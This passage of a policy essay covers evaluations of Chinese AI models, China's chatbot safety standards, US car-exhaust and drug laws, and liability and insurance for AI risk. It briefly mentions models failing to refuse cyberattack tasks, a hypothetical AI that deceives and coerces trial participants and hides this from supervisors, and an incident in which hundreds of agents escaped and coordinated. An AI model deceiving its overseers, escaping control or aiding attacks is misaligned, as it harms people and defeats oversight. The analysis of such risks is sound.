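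The comparison may also overstate the gap between the two countries. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the podcast's host argues that much of the reported difference would disappear without these two companies. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, but he also cites supporting rankings from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and the American researcher Adam Gleave. CAISI is not neutral either, as its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

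The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. This pattern is consistent with the developer training the model mainly to satisfy Chinese officials. But a model that learned from Chinese websites would pick up official views even without such training, so the results are only suggestive evidence of the rule's influence.

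Newer Chinese models do better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests even when testers used a public jailbreak, and that none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, helped write the 2024 document. The required scores had not changed since then, so a higher pass mark cannot explain the improvement. The 2025 standard's new duty to guard against adversarial attacks may have helped a little.

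Most of the remaining weaknesses are in areas that the Chinese scores leave out. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it refused none of the ten tasks testers gave it that involved building working cyberattacks. CAISI ran a downloaded copy, so Z.ai's own service might have blocked more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar failure in Kimi K3, a stronger model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of a simulated break-in at a company.

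### Did the tests lead to more research?

TC260-003 created work for companies, since each must have at least 3,000 test questions, a list of about 10,000 forbidden keywords and classifiers that cover all 31 harms. Some of this work could be useful beyond censorship, because a classifier that recognises banned political content works in much the same way as one that blocks advice on weapons. But companies do not have to publish their questions or tools, so outsiders cannot easily learn from them or judge whether they contain anything new.

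Chinese research on AI safety has grown a great deal. *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. According to the podcast, Concordia's database shows a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The two counts may use different methods.

It is much harder to credit the tests with this growth. More than half of the six months in the 2024 count had passed before TC260 released its document. The papers also study subjects outside the tests, such as self-replication, deception and whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Most of the researchers work at universities, which the 2023 measures exempt unless they offer a service to the public. The counts could miss a real effect, though, because they cover only frontier safety and exclude research on filtering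 prohibited content.

There are other likely causes. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment found mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about extreme risks. Chinese researchers also follow foreign work closely. Slides at the July 2026 launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University showed the logos of METR, Redwood Research and UK AISI. More capable models give researchers in China and elsewhere more to study.

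China's share of AI safety research does not suggest an unusually strong incentive either. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a count by Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that 18% of the most-cited AI safety articles had authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 44% for American ones. Chinese authors were also less common in safety than in AI research generally. The count includes only articles with English titles or abstracts, so it probably understates Chinese work. Still, the United States produced more of the most-cited research without comparable required scores.

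### China turns to frontier risks

In October 2023, *New report on the state of AI safety in China* said that China was not yet using its registry and safety reviews to address frontier risks, but could adapt them to do so. The government has moved slowly in that direction. In February 2025, China gained a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment has studied.

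China's work on AI safety sped up in 2026. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, a new working group on AI safety met for the first time on 31 March, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 then listed agent safety and safeguards among its priorities for the year. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and biological risks from AI, and that TC260 had published the third version of its broader safety framework.

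Official opinion varies. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, which agrees with later British and American results. Chinese officials therefore had domestic evidence of a danger that the required scores don't measure.

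Companies have also started to act on some of these dangers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and by late October Concordia was reporting new limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi. But Chinese companies that promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for frontier risks have not done so. The podcast's host suspects that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job. If he is right, China's approach may lead companies to do little about a danger until the government has written a test for it, and the scores would not show this.

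## Car exhaust and drug trials: two older laws ahead of the science

Developers mostly already know how to do the work needed to meet China's chatbot scores. Two older US laws required more than industry could deliver when Congress passed them. A 1970 law required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within about five years, although no car on sale came close. A 1962 law required drug companies to prove that their medicines worked, although many had never run a study that could prove it. Carmakers met the final limits years late, and the drug law probably kept some useful medicines off the market. But the car law led carmakers to put catalytic converters on nearly every new American car, and the drug law made controlled trials a normal part of selling a medicine.

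### A limit that no car on sale could meet

In the 1960s, the federal government set exhaust limits that existing technology could meet, which gave carmakers little reason to improve it. Buyers gave them little reason either, because cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that consumers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that regulation had to shape the market. In 1969 the government sued the four largest manufacturers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

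The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 were technology-forcing. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less hydrocarbon (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% a year later. Congress let companies choose the device, which they could develop themselves or license from someone else (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the 90% cut "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

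Congress allowed for the possibility that the companies were right. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the 1975 limits by one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them, suitable technology was not available, and a delay was essential to the public interest. Congress also asked the National Academy of Sciences to study whether the limits were feasible, so the EPA would not have to rely on the industry's word.

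### The court case over the 1975 deadline

Five companies asked for the postponement in spring 1972. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973), the EPA had results from 500 test cars, 116 of which belonged to makers of catalysts and similar equipment. Only one car had met both limits, and none had driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them. The EPA refused the postponement anyway, because it predicted that the companies could improve their systems in time.

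Its prediction used a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Suppose a car emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbon per mile after 4,000 miles. To account for aging, the EPA multiplied Ford's emissions by about 0.8, which gives 0.24 grams, below the limit of 0.41. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5, which gives 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit. A factor below 1 meant that cars would become cleaner with age. The EPA assumed that owners would replace the catalyst once, but it never properly explained why there should be no deterioration. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of catalyst, so the EPA started with the emissions of a GM car without one and assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would work just as well.

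The court found these assumptions too weak to outweigh the actual test results and told the EPA to reconsider within 60 days, but it left the 90% target alone. Its main reason for the ruling was that wrongly refusing a delay would do much more harm than wrongly granting one. An unnecessary delay would do little damage, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, it would in theory have to stop carmakers from selling their cars, but nobody believed the government would shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended.

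The court thought the government would more likely relax the limits at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had tried hardest to meet them. A company that expects this has a good reason not to be first. Ford, for example, was ahead of General Motors, but cars with strict emission controls used more fuel and accelerated less well. If Ford had prepared for the strict limit and the EPA then relaxed it, Ford would have had to compete with GM cars that were nicer to drive.

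Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate "dynamometer extrapolations" and similar technical details. He wanted companies and other experts to be able to question the EPA's methods before it decided. Such questioning would probably have exposed the odd deterioration factor much sooner.

### The catalytic converter

The EPA then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits for 1975 cars, an option the court had suggested. Most manufacturers met those limits by fitting the exhaust pipe with a catalytic converter, a canister containing a coating of metals such as platinum. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen on the metal surface to form water and carbon dioxide.

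Nitrogen oxides were harder to make harmless than the other two pollutants, because a catalyst has to remove oxygen from them but add it to the others. A three-way catalyst can do both at once, but only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range. That needs an exhaust sensor and electronic engine control, which became common in 1981.

Congress and the EPA postponed the final limits several times, and in 1977 Congress also weakened the one for nitrogen oxides.

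| Pollutant | Limit set after the 1970 law, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a weaker limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The carmakers' claim that they could not meet the original schedule was therefore right, or at least never disproved. But they were wrong about the consequences, since the industry survived and new cars eventually emitted over 95% less of all three pollutants. The EPA estimated the cost of the 90% cut at about $746 per car.

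Because Congress had left the method open, companies tried several. Honda built an engine that burned fuel more cleanly, and Chrysler used one that ran on a thinner mixture of fuel and air. Ford put its catalyst on a solid block, while General Motors used pellets. If Congress had required one of these devices in 1970, it could easily have chosen a poor one.

Even so, the deadline narrowed the research. Congress had hoped that companies would study new kinds of engine, but the companies had invested billions in the existing one and mostly looked for devices to attach to it. The court suspected that even an extra year would be too short for a new approach. The statute required no particular device, but its timetable favoured one that companies could add quickly. This is a milder form of the lock-in that opponents of early regulation fear.

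### What the patents show

In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) counted patents to find out whether the rules led to more invention. They searched US records by keyword and patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 successful patent applications by companies for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose steeply in the early 1970s, then fell to fewer than 50 patents a year. It recovered from the late 1980s, when California and then Congress tightened the limits again.

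Lee and colleagues then estimated how closely patenting followed the strictness of the rules in each of seven periods. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of a car's emission controls, usually from the year before, and allowed for the total number of car patents in case carmakers were inventing more of everything. Patenting rose significantly with strictness in only two periods, 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress had just passed its two most demanding laws. The coefficient, which measures how strongly patents rose with cost, was 0.061 in the early 1970s and 0.003 in the early 1990s.

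The timing is good evidence that the laws mattered, and the same two periods stood out when carmakers and their suppliers were analyzed separately. The size of the coefficients is less reliable. The researchers assumed that the cost of the devices did not change from 1970 to 1972, so the early figure rests on very little variation. Counting patents also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the three-way catalyst. The fall in patenting after 1974 fits the postponements, but companies may also have had less to invent once they had settled on the converter.

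The study also tested a popular theory that strict rules at home make domestic companies more competitive, but the support was weak. After allowing for foreign companies' patents, the researchers found only a faint link for American firms in the early 1970s and none in the 1990s.

Research on a different pollutant, sulphur dioxide from power plants, supports the main finding. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation stimulated invention more than public research spending did. Companies also responded to rules they only expected. Public research spending could presumably still matter more in a field where basic knowledge is missing.

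### Proof that a drug works

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe. They did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object before a deadline. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on expensive drugs of doubtful value. A former medical director of a drug company testified that other industries had to rely on their successes, while drug companies "market so many of their failures".

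The hearings alone would probably not have produced a law. Then doctors in Europe found that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old rules, but some doctors had received it for experimental use. The public alarm gave Congress a reason to act, although the main new duty in the law it passed concerned effectiveness rather than safety.

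Under the 1962 amendments, a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA decided that it was effective as well as safe. The company had to submit its plans for human trials, and the FDA could change or stop them. Congress defined the necessary proof as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

A controlled trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not. Suppose 70 out of 100 people recover within a week of taking a cold remedy. If 70 out of 100 similar people recover in the same time without it, the remedy has done nothing. British researchers published a famous randomised trial of a tuberculosis drug in 1948, so the method was available. But companies had little reason to use it, because a trial was expensive and might show that a profitable drug was useless.

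The FDA took until 1970 to spell out in detail what made a study adequate and well controlled. It also had to apply the standard to drugs already on sale. The National Academy of Sciences organised expert panels to review more than 3,000 products that the FDA had approved since 1938. One was Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics. Its maker, Upjohn, went to court to keep it on the market, but in 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success was not evidence that a drug worked. By 1984 the FDA had found that about 1,050 of the roughly 3,400 products reviewed were ineffective.

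The duty created steady demand for statisticians, for hospitals willing to take part in trials, and for FDA staff who could tell a good trial from a bad one. Medicine might have moved in this direction anyway. A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that firms would have adopted many of the newer, more expensive safety tests on their own to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. That is plausible for safety, but the same pressure was weaker for effectiveness, since few patients sue over a harmless pill that does not work.

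### Peltzman's criticism

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that the number of new chemical entities (drugs whose active substance nobody has sold before) that companies introduced fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a model of the drug market:

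n = k(N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N* is the number of drugs companies would like to have available, and N is the number they already developed. N* depends on earlier sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors. When Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948–62, k was about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between N and N* each year. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

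Peltzman thought that most of the drugs lost because of the law would have been useful. He reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing ineffective drugs before 1962, they should have abandoned those drugs after a few years of disappointing results, but sales held up. Hospitals, which often chose drugs by committee, bought few of the pre-1962 drugs at first but more later. He put the value of the lost drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year. The law also reduced price competition, at a cost of about $50 million. It prevented at most $150 million of waste on ineffective drugs, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

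The calculation leaves out drug safety. Peltzman discussed safety in a separate work, where he reported that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look worse. A more serious problem is that his method largely measures a drug's value by whether doctors keep prescribing it. Doctors who see patients recover may keep prescribing a useless drug for years, a mistake that controlled trials are designed to correct.

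Peltzman's own figures also give the law some support. The American Medical Association doubted the effectiveness or value for money of 16 of the 80 drugs (20%) it evaluated from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman estimated how much money buyers wasted on the doubtful drugs. The waste on each year's new drugs fell from $17.3 million to $3.4 million a year, but in both periods it was roughly a third of the benefit that consumers got from new drugs. He concluded that the law had reduced waste only by reducing the number of new drugs. The Academy's review, still in progress when he wrote, later led the FDA to reject a much larger share of products. That share is not strictly comparable with his figures, because the review included many older drugs and combinations that he left out of his main analysis.

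### How much of the decline did the law cause?

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model failed to explain. They listed other possible causes: companies might already have made the easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and scientific advances had made safety tests more expensive. They found little support for the FDA's initial argument that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, since new drugs' share of total drug sales also fell, from 20% for those introduced in 1957–61 to 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71.

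Researchers used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effects from other causes. Thalidomide had affected Britain directly, and British companies worked with the same science. But Britain began safety reviews only in 1963 and did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

| New drugs discovered per $1 million of research | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9-fold |
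| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8-fold |

If American research productivity had declined only as much as British productivity, it would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5.9. Dividing 5.9 by 2.8 gives about 2.1, a rough estimate of how much the US law multiplied the cost of each new drug. More careful statistical models gave between 1.8 and 2.3. By this estimate, regulation accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

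The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962. British companies also designed drugs for the American market, so the US law probably raised their costs too, which would make the true American effect larger than the comparison shows. On the other hand, some of the extra spending went to trials that showed doctors whether a drug worked, and the number of new drugs per dollar doesn't count that knowledge.

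Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced innovation, but he was too confident in blaming it for the entire decline. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that drug innovation had also become more concentrated in large multinational companies. This is a predictable effect of requiring expensive evidence, because a small company has fewer sales over which to spread the expense.

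### When forcing works

The two laws produced different things mainly because exhaust was much easier to measure than the effects of drugs. By 1970 engineers could put a car through a standard driving test and weigh what came out of the exhaust pipe. The tests were imperfect, and in 1972 the EPA had to convert many results from other procedures. But the companies hardly disputed what 0.41 grams meant, only whether they could reach it, so Congress could set a number and leave them to find a device.

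No comparable number existed for medicines, because a painkiller and an antibiotic need different tests and many drugs had no trustworthy results. Congress instead required companies to test their drugs in controlled trials. It could do so because researchers already knew how to run such trials, even if companies seldom ran them. A legislature can thus demand a result before the technology exists, as long as the result can be measured. It can also demand measurements that no one has made yet if a sound method is known. Without a measurable result or a known method, companies can only supply whatever evidence the regulator will accept.

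The technology a law requires also has to be close to working. In 1972, catalysts already worked in test cars but didn't last long enough, and the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect five or six years late. The original limit on nitrogen oxides needed more new engineering and took effect 18 years late.

It helped that some companies stood to gain from strict rules. Catalyst makers could sell a new product to every carmaker, and suppliers filed slightly more than half of the emission-control patents. They also had their own test results, which the EPA obtained by subpoena, so the carmakers did not control all the evidence. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how regulators also used the hearings on the 1975 deadline to produce technical knowledge for themselves, companies, suppliers and consumer advocates.

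A regulator may also need power over more than the product. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so catalytic converters would have been useless if drivers could not buy unleaded fuel. Carmakers could not have arranged the switch to unleaded on their own. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how the EPA required new cars with converters to use unleaded petrol.

The penalty must be one that the government would really impose. The FDA had a large advantage here because it could refuse a single drug without closing the company that made it, while the EPA could hardly stop General Motors from selling cars. The drug law also set no deadline for a new medicine to succeed. A company could not sell it until the evidence was good enough, so the FDA did not have to choose between causing an industrial crisis and backing down. But patients suffered when this delayed a useful drug.

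In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compared the exhaust rules with federal car safety rules and argued that how a government carries out such policies strongly affects which technologies companies develop and adopt. Federal officials first proposed automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. By then, the same companies had been fitting catalytic converters for more than 20 years.

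When the government cannot credibly ban a product, it can set intermediate limits, as the EPA did for 1975 cars. Ford had told the agency that, under certain conditions, it could cut emissions to about half of what the 1974 rules allowed. A limit near that level made slower companies catch up without putting them at risk of closing. If the government announces such limits early enough, the leading company is not put at a disadvantage by having prepared.

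## Liability: when the threat of damages pays for research

Congress told carmakers and drug companies what they had to achieve, whereas liability law lets a company sell what it likes but may make it pay for the harm that results. The threat of large damages may lead the company to invest in research, depending on which liability rule the courts apply and how much the company can pay.

### Care, research and the bill for damages

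In the simplest economic model, a company spends x on care, meaning precautions it already knows about, and r on research into better ones. The chance of an accident, p(x,r), falls as x or r rises, and H is the harm an accident would do. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it chooses x and r to minimise

x + r + p(x,r)·H

The company will increase its research budget until an extra dollar reduces expected damages by only a dollar. If H includes all the harm to other people, the amount of research that minimizes the company's total cost, including expected damages, is also the best amount for society.

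Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay damages for an accident. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm. The usual precautions cost $5 million and leave a 1% chance of an accident, and $4 million of research would halve that chance.

| | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| Usual precautions | $5 million | $5 million |
| Research | $0 | $4 million |
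| Expected harm | $10 million | $5 million |
| Company's cost under strict liability | $15 million | $14 million |
| Company's cost under negligence, if the usual precautions count as reasonable care | $5 million | $9 million |

Doing the research saves the company $1 million under strict liability but leaves it $4 million worse off under negligence. Under negligence, the company therefore skips the research, and the victims bear the extra harm without compensation. A negligence rule can still reward research that makes the usual precautions cheaper, but it gives a company that is already careful enough to avoid liability no reason to become safer.

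Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. Tort law lets victims sue for damages. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, and that a duty of reasonable care would only require developers to adopt well-established practices. Strict liability would reward them for going further. It is also easier to apply in one respect, because a court does not have to decide what care a very technical field requires. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

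The formula leaves out the uncertainty of research. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models research as drawing one design after another from a fixed range of possible safety levels. A company stops when it expects the next attempt to cost more than it saves, so a company that pays for all the harm should keep trying longer than one that pays for half.

### The T.J. Hooper

American courts do not always accept an industry's habits as reasonable care. The leading case began in March 1928, when two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York with three coal barges each. A gale struck off New Jersey, and the last barge in each line sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a radio warning the evening before, while the tugs could still have taken shelter. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board belonged to the captains and did not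 work.

Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable in *The Tj Hooper*. He accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Hand had unusually good evidence of what a careful captain would have done, because four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning.

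The ruling should help an AI safeguard spread once somebody has it. A developer whose model gave a terrorist advice on weapons could hardly defend itself by showing that many rivals had no classifier against such advice, since Anthropic and others already run such classifiers at a reasonable cost. But the tugs' owner was at fault for failing to provide a radio that anyone could buy. A company that neglects research into a safeguard that does not exist yet would probably not be liable for negligence, unless the court treats research as part of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have encouraged courts to do so by making the rigour of a developer's own investigation relevant.

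### Dangers that nobody could have known about

Even under strict liability, a state-of-the-art defence can make research unprofitable, because the producer pays nothing if the knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Suppose that if the company in the table does no research, there is only a 20% chance that a court would find the defect discoverable. The company then expects to pay 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. Spending $4 million on research halves the expected harm to $5 million, but it also makes the danger known and raises the chance to 60%. The company now expects to pay $3 million in damages, which is $1 million more than without the research, in addition to the $4 million it spent.

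The defence does not always backfire like this. A company gains little from ignorance if it expects someone else to discover the danger soon. European courts also read the defence narrowly. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that companies are judged against the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry usually does, but only if that knowledge was accessible when the product went on sale. Findings in a rival's private files would presumably not count, so one company's secrecy can protect others from liability.

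### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. If it can pay at most W and the harm H is larger than W, it chooses care x and research r to minimise x + r + p(x,r)·W, which leaves out the harm above W.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in harm, the company can pay $20 billion, and a research project would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Society | Company |
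|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the research | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | 1% × $20 billion = $200 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the research | 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million | 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million |
| Gain from the research | $500 million | $100 million |

If the research costs $200 million, society would have a net gain of $300 million, but the company would lose $100 million. The company therefore does not do the research, and would do it only if it had more than $40 billion to lose.

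The leading AI developers probably have more than that, since each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth over $20 billion. Shares are a poor source of compensation because their price would collapse after a catastrophe, but the owners would still lose the money, which should make them careful. For larger harms, the incentive is again too weak, because a company worth $200 billion would take account of only a fifth of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

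### What happened when companies faced more liability

The best-known evidence suggests that liability can encourage research. *Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared what large American manufacturers spent on liability insurance, a measure of their legal risk, with the share of sales they spent on research in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised that share by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%.

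The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as we would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But companies that launch many new products may both do more research and pay more for insurance, so comparing companies cannot fully establish that liability caused the extra research. Viscusi and Moore also counted research of every kind, so nobody knows how much of the extra 15% went to safety.

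Changes in the law give better evidence of causation. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier finding that medical device patenting fell significantly after US states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who fear lawsuits have more reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, and manufacturers therefore have more reason to invent them.

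Their study of medical implants found that liability can also do the opposite. In the late 1980s, jaw implants and silicone breast implants turned out to have widespread problems. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of materials then withdrew from the market for all kinds of implants, where they had little business to lose.

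Galasso and Luo used software to identify implant inventions from the text of US medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, because those had obvious problems of their own, and compared the rest with other medical devices. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. US companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could still buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants does not explain the result. The polymer makers' own patenting did not fall.

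In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused, so this is not the net cost of the lawsuits.

They expect similar trouble wherever a large supplier sells a general-purpose input to many small companies that might go bankrupt if sued, and mention AI as a likely case. A frontier developer might, for example, refuse to sell access to start-ups that build medical chatbots. But DuPont sold a raw material and left the implant makers to test whether their products were safe, while a frontier developer decides much of how its model behaves. A general exemption for developers would therefore remove the incentive to do safety research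 from the companies best able to do it. A narrower exemption could cover harms that only the start-up could have prevented, such as those caused by loading the wrong dosage tables into its chatbot.

Galasso and Luo found a milder effect in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of lawsuits against leading device companies. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where someone had sued, even if they were not defendants. They did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow. So they seem to have kept inventing but become more hesitant to release new products. Supporters of liability may want some delay of this kind before a frontier model is released.

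Critics still have a point about products that prevent accidents. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that liability hits new products with uncertain risks especially hard, and that it often blocks innovations that would have made people safer. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a product only if its risks exceed its benefits. That is true only if the company receives all the benefits. Suppose an AI tool for discovering drugs would bring society $100 million in benefits and do $40 million of expected harm, but its maker would earn only $30 million before damages. The maker would drop it, although it would leave society $60 million better off. Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits or prizes, which is sensible, but a government would have to find the money.

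The evidence therefore supports moderate liability that companies can predict and mostly afford. It is much less informative about catastrophic risk, because none of these studies covers a harm that could bankrupt the largest companies in an industry.

### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or bring down the courts. He would make the company pay earlier, through punitive damages (damages on top of compensation) after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

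In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

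American law makes such an award very difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer law review article, acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The award in the example is also 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Legislators could drop the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit might remain.

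The size of the award also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the true chance were 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million, and at 2% it would be $20 billion. Weil calls this a formidable problem but points out that regulators face it too, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer detailed regulation. But one failure is weak evidence of how likely a much worse one is, and a jury that has just heard from the victims may well overestimate it.

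A court would also have to account for dangerous systems that don't cause a small accident first. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused one, a company would face a 10% chance of paying $2 billion, an expected cost of $200 million. The award would have to be ten times larger to make the company take the whole risk into account.

The attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but showed that hundreds of agents could escape and work together. Weil admits that his scheme would not deter a company that expects no such warning before a catastrophe. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The discussion below the summary therefore proposes giving great weight to how much the precautions against small accidents would also reduce that larger risk.

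Punitive damages might also discourage companies in a race from releasing products too early. Galasso and Luo cite a theoretical paper by Florian Baumann and Klaus Heine in which such damages offset the competitive pressure to do so. An AI developer tempted to release early because of a rival would then have a financial reason to wait.

### Insurance

A government can also raise W by requiring developers to buy insurance. Weil proposes that the required coverage increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors agreed to set aside enough money. This would give a more cautious party a say in deployment and make the developer pay for the risk before any harm occurs.

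Suppose the company in the $100 billion catastrophe example had to buy $30 billion of insurance. The research would still reduce the company's own expected losses by $100 million. It would also reduce the insurer's expected payout by $150 million (0.5% × $30 billion). If the premium fell by the same amount, the company would gain $250 million from research that costs $200 million, so it would do the research.

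This works only if the insurer can tell that the research has lowered the risk. If the premium stays the same, the company's gain falls back to $100 million. Car and home insurers can compare thousands of past claims, but insurers have almost no data on catastrophes caused by AI, and tests of frontier models are a poor substitute. So insurance needs some of the same science as a strict law, although an insurer can adjust its premium each year as it learns more.

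Insurers may also decline to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. One faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once, which is much worse for an insurer than many separate accidents. If a law requires insurance that nobody will sell, it effectively bans all but the richest developers.

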